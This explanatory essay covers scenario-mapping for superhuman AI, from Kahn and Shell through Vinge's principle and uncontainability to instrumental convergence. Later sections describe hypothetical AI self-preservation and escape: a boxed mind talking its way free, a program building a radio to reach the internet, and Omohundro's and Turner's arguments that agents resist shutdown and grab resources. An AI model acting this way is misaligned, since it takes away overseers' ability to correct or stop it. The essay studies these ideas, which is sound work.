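# Scenario-mapping for superhuman AI: what people can and cannot foresee, and how they reason without precedent

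## What scenario-mapping is and why superhuman AI strains it

Scenario-mapping is the practice of writing out several ways the future could go, each in enough detail to reason about, and then deciding what to do with all of them in mind. Military analysts developed it during the Cold War to think about nuclear conflict, and oil companies adapted it from the late 1960s. Researchers and governments now apply it to superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans. No system yet does so at nearly everything, and people who have thought hard about the question disagree on whether scenarios can teach us much about such a system.

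### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of how one possible future could come about, often without a probability attached. A forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or about how likely it is, that people can later score.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. In November 2026, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) reported that one of the seven problems had been solved. If the panel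 counts that as a yes, the forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and the confident quarter gets about 0.04 while the doubtful quarter gets 0.49. These scores are weak evidence of who forecasts well without results from a few hundred more questions.

A scenario might describe a laboratory whose AI systems take over most of its research and do years of work in months, with governments finding out when the laboratory is already far ahead of everyone else. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a well-known scenario about the near future of AI. No single event would settle whether such an account was right. A reader can turn parts of it into forecasts by adding dates and thresholds, but it is mostly useful for showing how events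 connect: who would know what, at which point, and what they could still do about it.

### From RAND to Shell

Most accounts, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, trace the method to Herman Kahn, a nuclear war strategist at the RAND Corporation. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits the word to Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND and borrowed it from Hollywood, where it meant the outline of a proposed film. The wars Kahn studied had not happened, so in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) he recommended scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. He denied that they were predictions and thought "we should expect to go on being surprised".

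In the same year, two planners from Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise Kahn led on the world up to 2000, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios. Shell was then planning with six-year forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls a first trial in France in 1970. His team took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, gave each two possible values, and got four scenarios. These were nearly useless, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice.

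According to Wack, it did help to separate the uncertain from the "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. Wack's team found something similar in the oil market. Demand was climbing, spare capacity was vanishing, and some of the Gulf producers were about to earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to hold back output and let the price rise. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management a set of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came earlier, in the autumn of 1973.

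This is a participant's account of his own success, and even he reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* describes a "mythologization" of the method and stresses that Shell also used its first scenarios to alert British and American policymakers to the oil producers' cartel. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that prediction was never really the method's purpose. There is separate evidence on whether the method makes organisations better at anything.

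### The two-axis method

The best-known version of scenario planning today is close to the French grid that disappointed Wack. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* describes it as part of the approach of the Global Business Network, a consultancy Wack co-founded in 1988. A British government worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), presents the procedure as an exercise that takes an afternoon.

The group begins with a list of at least ten "critical uncertainties", which are matters that are both important and hard to predict. For AI these might include the cost of computing power, public tolerance of automation, the speed of progress, and who controls the strongest systems. The group then restates each one as a line between two opposite outcomes. The line for speed of progress runs from gradual, where years pass between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far exceeds them, to rapid, where the same change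 takes weeks or months. The line for concentration of control runs from many developers with comparable systems to a single company or government with a large lead. Participants sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant line in each.

Suppose these two win. Crossing them gives four boxes, and the participants spend about fifteen minutes on each, working out how politics, jobs, the economy and international relations would differ from today. Then they name the futures, taking care that the names don't betray which one they prefer. A group with a taste for rivers might end up with this:

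| | Many developers keep pace | One or a few pull ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual progress** | *Delta.* Each advance reaches the market before the next one. Regulators have time, but hundreds of developers to watch. | *Canal.* A few companies own most of the computing power and rent out AI like electricity. Regulators know whom to call, and the worry is dependence. |
| **Rapid progress** | *Rapids.* Several rivals automate their research within months of one another. None dares to stop for testing, because the others might not. | *Waterfall.* One laboratory leaves the rest behind before outsiders notice. A great deal hangs on a handful of people and on whether their systems do as instructed. |

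Scenario-mapping becomes useful when planners test a policy in every box. A yearly government inspection of the most capable models, for example, works well in Canal. In Delta the inspectors arrive in time but cannot cover everybody, and in Rapids or Waterfall the decisive months could fall between two visits. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities came in the late 2020s. They suggest triggers for rethinking a plan, such as the point where AI systems do more than half of AI research. A planner who had pictured only Delta would probably not have thought to add such a trigger.

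One weakness of the grid is that its axes may not be independent, even though its four boxes look equally plausible. In this example, very rapid progress could itself give one project a lead that no other project closes, which would leave Rapids almost empty. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises teams to ask which of their drivers are interdependent before choosing two. Using only two axes also leaves out other factors. Neither axis here covers whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, so a group could fill in Delta, Canal and Rapids without discussing it. FoAM adds that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

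### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

An insurer does not know which houses will burn this year, but does know roughly how many in every thousand will. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used the word "risk" only for cases like this, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. In "uncertainty" they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. How often a given chatbot makes mistakes on a standard test is a matter of risk, since anyone can run the test ten thousand times. How fast progress would go once AI did most AI research is a matter of Knightian uncertainty.

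Knight also noticed that people who face a one-off case still express their opinion as a fraction, as if they had counted successes in a series of trials, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. Most of the numbers that people attach to the arrival of superhuman AI are opinions of this kind. They aren't based on a record of past cases, though that doesn't make them worthless.

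Donald Rumsfeld made another pair of terms famous when he used them at a press briefing in 2002 as US secretary of defense. In his book *Known and Unknown*, he explains that a known unknown is a gap in knowledge that people know they have, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme. An unknown unknown is an outcome or factor that the planner has not thought of at all. Rumsfeld's example is the attack of September 11, 2001. The hijackers had thought of that attack, so whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is in question. Sometimes another person could have pointed out what the planner missed.

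Knight separates risk from uncertainty by whether anyone knows how often each outcome occurs, while Rumsfeld separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns by whether the planner has thought of the question. Both axes of the grid above are known unknowns, and both are uncertain in Knight's sense. Planners cannot draw an axis for an unknown unknown because they have not thought of it. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) lists the internet, financial crashes and pandemics among the events that can radically change a scenario, and notes that formal methods frequently miss such events.

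Planners also call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Superhuman AI seems a clear case. Sarma and colleagues remark that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about it.

### Transformative, general and superhuman

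Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, which modellers often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by its breadth. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, treats narrow and general AI as two ends of a spectrum, with tasks becoming vaguer and domains wider towards the general end. Superhuman AI is defined by its level of performance. It may be narrow, like a chess program that beats every grandmaster, or general, in which case it outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain and is also called superintelligence.

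Either can occur without the other. A few narrow systems for designing drugs and materials might transform the world without any general AI, while a superintelligence in a sealed laboratory would transform nothing while its makers kept it there. Forecasts depend heavily on which definition is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

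### Where the method strains

Wack wondered why Shell's managers could handle the uncertainty of drilling for oil but not the uncertainty he presented to them. He concluded that geology gave them theories, surveys and similar rock formations to compare. Superhuman AI offers much less. Nobody has seen a general system of this kind, so Knight's group of instances is empty. Forecasters' records help little, because some predicted dates for human-level AI have passed and proved wrong, but none can prove right until such AI exists, so nobody can yet tell who is good at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had failed. Kahn's invented case histories fill the gap only partly, because an invented case contains only what its author put into it. Looking for predetermined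 elements helps somewhat more. Chips on order and data centres under construction are like rain that has already fallen, though people understand how computing power turns into capability less well than they understand how water moves down the Ganges. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal of the resources available for training, but add that these resources are necessary for capability, not sufficient.

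Superhuman AI also strains scenario-mapping because scenario writers have usually predicted what other players will do by imagining themselves in their place. Wack's team calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink, concluded that Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output, and remarked, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Kahn considered a scenario plausible only if the people in it behaved as analysts believe decision-makers are likely to behave. This approach works when the player and the analyst are about equally clever. An AI system that searches for options better than the planner does may choose one the planner never thought of, and then the planner's own best move is poor evidence of what the system will do. Wack's team inferred what Iran would want from its situation, then what means it would choose, and the difficulty with AI is plainly worse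 for the second inference.

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change what it predicts, because it reaches the people who build, fund and regulate AI. The standard example of this effect is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, and Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm expected to fall behind if it didn't keep pace. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic AI forecasts can likewise speed up the progress they predict by attracting money and talent, and pessimistic ones can slow it. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it will later look like a mistake, which makes forecasts harder to score where the stakes are highest. Forecasts don't always change behaviour, however. Shell warned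 the governments of the main oil-consuming countries of the coming oil shock, and Wack concluded that they would react only after it happened. Forecasts and outcomes probably influence each other more strongly in AI, because forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives. For the same reason, they may well make similar errors.

### Where AI stands, and five views of what follows

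As of December 2026, AI achieves superhuman results in some domains but far from all. Mathematics is the clearest case. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community around Lean, a program for checking proofs, has declared "full confidence" in the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises press coverage of METR's results, reports that progress on tasks a computer can check remains exponential. It adds that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, and that the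 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, often expert but well behind people in some important areas.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what anyone can say about future AI systems. Some think nobody can usefully foresee what a mind far more capable than their own would do. Others think we can often predict where a capable agent will end up, even if we can't predict how it will get there. Another group thinks detailed scenarios are worth writing because adding dates and actors reveals gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. People who doubt that AI will bring a sharp break from the past say earlier technologies, such as electricity, are the best guide to it. Many planners would rather look for measures that work tolerably well across many possible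 futures than try to pick the right one.

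## The view that a superhuman mind cannot be foreseen

In 1966 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made far more intelligent by a link to a computer. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with such a link. When he once tried a similar story, John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge recalling that he had only extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Such a character is hard to write because the author has to think of a genius's ideas himself, though he can invent a character much braver than he is.

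Scenario writers have the same trouble with a superhuman AI, and some people conclude that scenarios become useless once they include one.

### The wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) turned his difficulty as a writer into a claim about history. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. It could also design more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last. He called the point where "our models must be discarded" the Singularity, and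 thought that science-fiction writers had noticed it first, as "an opaque wall across the future".

Vernor Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from a human one in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind, and that still seems true of many scenarios. A laboratory whose AI does years of research in months is fairly easy to write about, because the writer knows what years of research look like.

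Vinge stated the claim more strongly in 2007 than in 2005. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said only that what follows the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable" than what followed earlier advances. He treated the Singularity as one of four scenarios and told his audience to admit that scenario planning "does not cover the space of all surprises". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our chance of imagining events after the Singularity to a flatworm's chance of imagining opera. He concluded that long-term thinking is impractical in any future that contains a Singularity, and spent the rest of the talk on futures without one.

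Scenarios about the future beyond the wall could still be useful if that future is merely less knowable, though they will be worse than other scenarios, but they are worth nothing if we are flatworms. Vinge didn't keep to the flatworm version. In 1993 he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up, and asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He could not say what the advice would be, but he was confident about the result. He also hoped that people could influence how the Singularity begins, which makes sense only if they can foresee that some beginnings are better than others.

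### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the idea a more exact form. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Suppose a person could predict, at every turn, the exact move Deep Blue will make.
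2. Anyone who knows which move Deep Blue would make can make that move.
3. So this person could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than this person.
5. So this person cannot predict every move Deep Blue will make.

The domain has to be rich enough that people don't already know the best play. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition because anyone can learn to play it perfectly. Superhuman play is therefore impossible, and a perfect opponent's moves are rarely surprising.

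The view also holds only if the predictor has limited time and no machine to help. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Arbital page that anyone could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A person with a copy of the program could run it instead. AI developers can similarly run a new model before they release it, but they will see exactly what it will do only if the test matches the real situation.

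Even where these conditions hold, a decent amateur can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because many are close to forced, such as recapturing a piece. The argument shows only that a weaker player will miss enough of the others to lose. The argument also depends on the second premise, that knowing the move is enough to play it. That holds in chess but not in sprinting, where anyone can predict that the champion will run straight down the lane. If an AI system were superhuman only because it was fast or ran as a million copies, its choices might be quite easy to predict.

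Suppose a company asks a superhuman AI to cut a data centre's electricity bill. The code it writes would be an exact action, moving work to the hours when power is cheap would be a kind of action, and a lower bill would be the result. Vinge's principle applies to the code, since an engineer who could predict every line could have written it. But an engineer may foresee that the system will reschedule work and still be unable to do it as well, so the principle doesn't apply to the kind of action. It doesn't apply to the result either, because the engineer may foresee a lower bill without knowing the code, just as a spectator can be sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing its next move.

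### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended this reasoning from chess to decisions of every kind. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The paper offers a proof by contradiction that no person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

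The proof has the same structure as Vinge's principle but leaves out one condition, a limit on the predictor's time. It would therefore also cover someone who traced the system's calculations by hand over millions of years, and it isn't obvious that such a person would be as smart as the system. The proof also reaches a contradiction only if the person predicts every decision. Someone who got nine out of ten right would not have to be a superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts most of this. He grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he makes quite a bold prediction about kinds of action, which is that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are.

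His conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" also assumes that nobody can guarantee safety without knowing every action in advance. Some guarantees don't require that knowledge. If a chess program passes every move through a checker that rejects illegal ones, its users can be certain that it will never play an illegal move, even though they can't predict which moves it will play. Harmful actions in the real world are much harder to define than illegal chess moves. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will reach 100 percent safety, but it is not part of his proof.

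Yampolskiy also appeals to two general results about computation. The first, Rice's theorem, implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. This applies to simple programs as much as to intelligent ones, and it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. The second is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable when described more coarsely. Like the proof, both results count most against forecasts of fine detail.

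### Strategies nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. This is a broader problem than being unable to predict its exact moves. The agent need not be smarter than we are, because even a mediocre system can surprise people if it searches among options they rarely consider. The same agent may be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't tip the board over.

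Yudkowsky warns against relying too much on such boundaries, because every game and every computer is part of the larger world. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

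In the data-centre example, the system might exploit a property of the cooling equipment that no engineer knows about, and an engineer who read the plan might expect the bill to go up. Nobody could list such a strategy in advance. Strong uncontainability therefore rules out predicting some kinds of action, unlike Vinge's principle or Yampolskiy's proof.

Some results may be impossible to predict as well. A medieval householder who trusted a visitor from the future to cool the house could correctly predict that it would be cool. But the householder might also have believed that no device could make a room colder than everything around it, and so been wrong about what was possible. Scenario writers risk the same mistake whenever they treat something as a fixed limit.

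Yampolskiy quotes two arguments that superhuman AI would often be uncontainable in this sense. The first is that some domains, including human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and newly discovered ways to exploit them have often surprised people. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people in the twentieth, though both were human. But people understand some domains very well. Chemists know enough about reactions to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

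The historical argument is more striking, but it seems weaker than it first appears. People in the twentieth century were not born any cleverer than people a thousand years earlier, but they had the results of a thousand years of experiments. To apply the precedent to AI, one has to assume that a superhuman system could gather a comparable stock of new facts quickly. That is easy to believe in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking, but harder in medicine, where a trial may take years however intelligent its designer is.

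### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without mentioning superior minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that no rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the future course of history. The second claim rests on the idea that anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the example of a Stone Age prophet who could not predict the invention of the wheel without explaining what a wheel is, and thereby inventing it.

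Popper was attacking theorists who claimed to have found the laws of history, and he explicitly allowed for other social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that one will come. The experts who thought in 2025 that AI would probably solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 did not need to know the proof, or even which problem it would be.

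Planners often need the content, though. It may be safe to predict that AI will help to find a much better battery, but much of the politics that would follow depends on details such as whether the battery needs a metal that only two countries mine.

Popper's argument also applies to human science, yet people have managed to plan for a world with human scientists. AI would change how much is discovered in a given time. If AI systems did thirty years of research in one year, predicting the next year would be about as hard as it was in 1996 to describe the science of 2026.

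Errors would also compound. Suppose a scenario runs through ten discoveries, each dependent on the one before, and the author has a 90 percent chance of getting the important features of each one right, given that the earlier ones were right. The chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. For thirty discoveries it is about 4 percent. This is probably the most persuasive version of Vinge's wall, because it doesn't require anything to be unimaginable, but it assumes that the outcome depends on every discovery in the chain. It largely doesn't apply to a forecast that would come true through many different chains, such as that computing will get cheaper.

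### A counterexample that was easy to check

Two events in 2026 help show which of these problems people have already met. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that a polynomial map is reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. A map that meets this condition never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, and the question was whether it could do so with two distant points.

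On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

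The mathematician Terence Tao went through the example a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map works in three dimensions, its determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes a brief calculation, but Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map, because 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once and a generic polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation, which starts from the fact that a typical cubic polynomial splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three different ways. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one of the steps.

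Here, the exact action was unpredictable. Apparently nobody had thought of this map, and anyone with the right training could see that it worked. The strong form does not apply, because mathematicians already had the facts they needed to check the example. A careful planner would also have allowed for the result, since a conjecture is either true or false.

A mathematical counterexample is unusually easy to check because it comes with its own proof. Other findings are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks later in July, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of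 the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem matches the claimed result. A proposal for a new tax system or a peace treaty would be harder to check than either attack.

### Ciphers that were weaker than people thought

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described a discovery about algorithms in current use, and said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from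 Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and there was no immediate threat.

The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So people had been relying on a false assumption, that no attacker could do better than the known methods. The medieval householder made the same mistake about what was possible, but the rules of this field are completely explicit, so people can evidently know a field's rules without knowing everything they allow.

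Cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many able people have tried to break it and failed, until recently with almost no help from AI. Those failures are good evidence about human attackers but weaker evidence about anything more capable. Chemists have a firmer basis for saying that no chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, because a well-tested theory describes what reactions can do to an atom. Scenario writers who set limits on what superhuman AI could do should prefer limits supported by such a theory to limits supported only by the fact that nobody has managed something yet.

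Everybody had, however, anticipated this general kind of event. Governments had already set timetables for replacing these ciphers, chiefly because a future quantum computer might break them. Whitehouse would not say whether the new threat involves quantum computers, but he thought the discovery should end any suggestion that the deadlines were optional. The companies say the replacement standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Even if planners were wrong about how the ciphers would become vulnerable, they were preparing for roughly the right result.

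While the methods are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks are strongly uncontainable. Specialists accepted them after seeing the evidence, but might have dismissed an outline alone. Neither case shows how common such strategies will be, because an idea that experts dismiss on sight usually goes no further. The public would hear of it only if somebody tried it anyway and it worked.

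## The view that results can be foreseen when the steps cannot

Deep Blue's programmers could not say which moves it would play against Kasparov, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. An agent's capability makes people less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Those who reason this way about superhuman AI accept Vinge's principle but think people can still know something about the outcome such a system will reach.

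This looks odd at first. The moves produce the result, so it seems that anyone who can't foresee the moves shouldn't be able to foresee how the game will end either.

### Two players, one forecast

Arbital resolves the puzzle with an imaginary opponent. Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves, has no idea which one it will choose, and gives each a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is vague but well calibrated, since Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20. If she instead faced RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using the probabilities she gave for Deep Blue, she should again give each move 5 percent. Her forecasts for the two opponents are identical in every position, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

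Forecasts of individual moves leave out how the moves fit together. If half the legal moves in each position were sound, RandomBlue would have about one chance in a trillion of playing forty sound moves in a row, whereas Deep Blue chooses every move to help it win. With unlimited time, the club player could work out which moves lead to a win, and her move forecasts would then reflect Deep Blue's strength. Because she doesn't have that time, her forecasts leave out some of what she knows about Deep Blue.

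If she gives every move a 5 percent chance, no move is more surprising than another. Suppose she studies the board further and gives 60 percent to an obvious recapture and 1 percent to a quiet pawn move on the far side. If Deep Blue plays the pawn move, it has compared the two and rated the pawn move higher. Deep Blue's ratings are usually right, so the move is probably much better than she thought, and she should lower her estimate of her chances of winning. If RandomBlue plays it, the move was only drawn at random, so she still has good reason to think it is bad and should expect to win sooner.

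A surprising move is evidence of a good plan only if we already have evidence that the player is strong. A reader of *Expected creative surprises*, an essay on the same idea, pointed out that when an opponent plays at random, the moves are just as hard to predict and the result is just as easy to predict, but the opponent loses. For an AI system, the evidence of strength has to come from its record. If a system has cut the electricity bill at fifty data centres and then sends a bizarre instruction to the cooling pumps, an engineer should probably expect an even lower bill. If it has never controlled pumps before, the instruction may be a mistake.

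The same reasoning supports forecasts about what a capable agent will not do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent efficient, relative to people, if it never makes a mistake that they can predict. A beginner doesn't know how a grandmaster will open, but can be sure the grandmaster won't allow a mate in two. Scenario writers can therefore rule out plots in which humanity survives only because a superhuman AI overlooked something the writer noticed, since that AI would be weaker than the one the writer meant to describe.

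### Forecasts without a known goal

People knew that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes three ways to predict a superintelligent agent's aims before anyone has seen it act.

One way to predict a system's goals is to look at its designers' intentions. If developers can reliably give a system the goal they choose, then anyone who knows what they want can predict what it will pursue, and the prediction becomes more reliable as the system becomes more intelligent. Developers can't yet do this reliably. Another way is to look at the human mind a system is based on. Bostrom had in mind a computer copy of a particular brain, which might keep that person's motives, though he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Today's leading systems instead learn from what people have written, which gives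 them a great deal of knowledge about human motives but not necessarily the motives themselves.

Bostrom's remaining way to predict an AI's behavior doesn't require knowing its final goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to prove theorems can both do more if they keep running, keep their present goals, think better, and have better technology and more resources.

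The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He thought that without special precautions it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anybody's safety. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to improve themselves, act rationally, protect their goals from change, avoid fooling themselves with false signals of success, protect themselves, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

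Arbital gives an example of reasoning in the other direction, from means to intelligence. Someone who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that something intelligent had designed the cables to carry electricity efficiently, without any idea what the electricity was for.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses mathematics to try to address the suspicion that drives like Omohundro's may be human instincts that people project onto machines. The agent in the paper moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward that depends on the state. It follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would earn it more reward.

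They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, the formula is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula averages over possible reward functions. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

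The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up, and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle. The new function makes that other state better than shutdown. For example, if an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, including shutdown, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to those states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other 18. With a thousand states, shutdown would be best in only one in a thousand orders. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

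The shutdown result holds for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, and so don't mind delay. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can observe only part of most real tasks and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that similar tendencies appear if a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But Turner wrote on his website that the original paper makes the mistake of assuming that a trained system pursues reward. Developers use reward to shape a system during training, but the resulting system may pursue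 something else.

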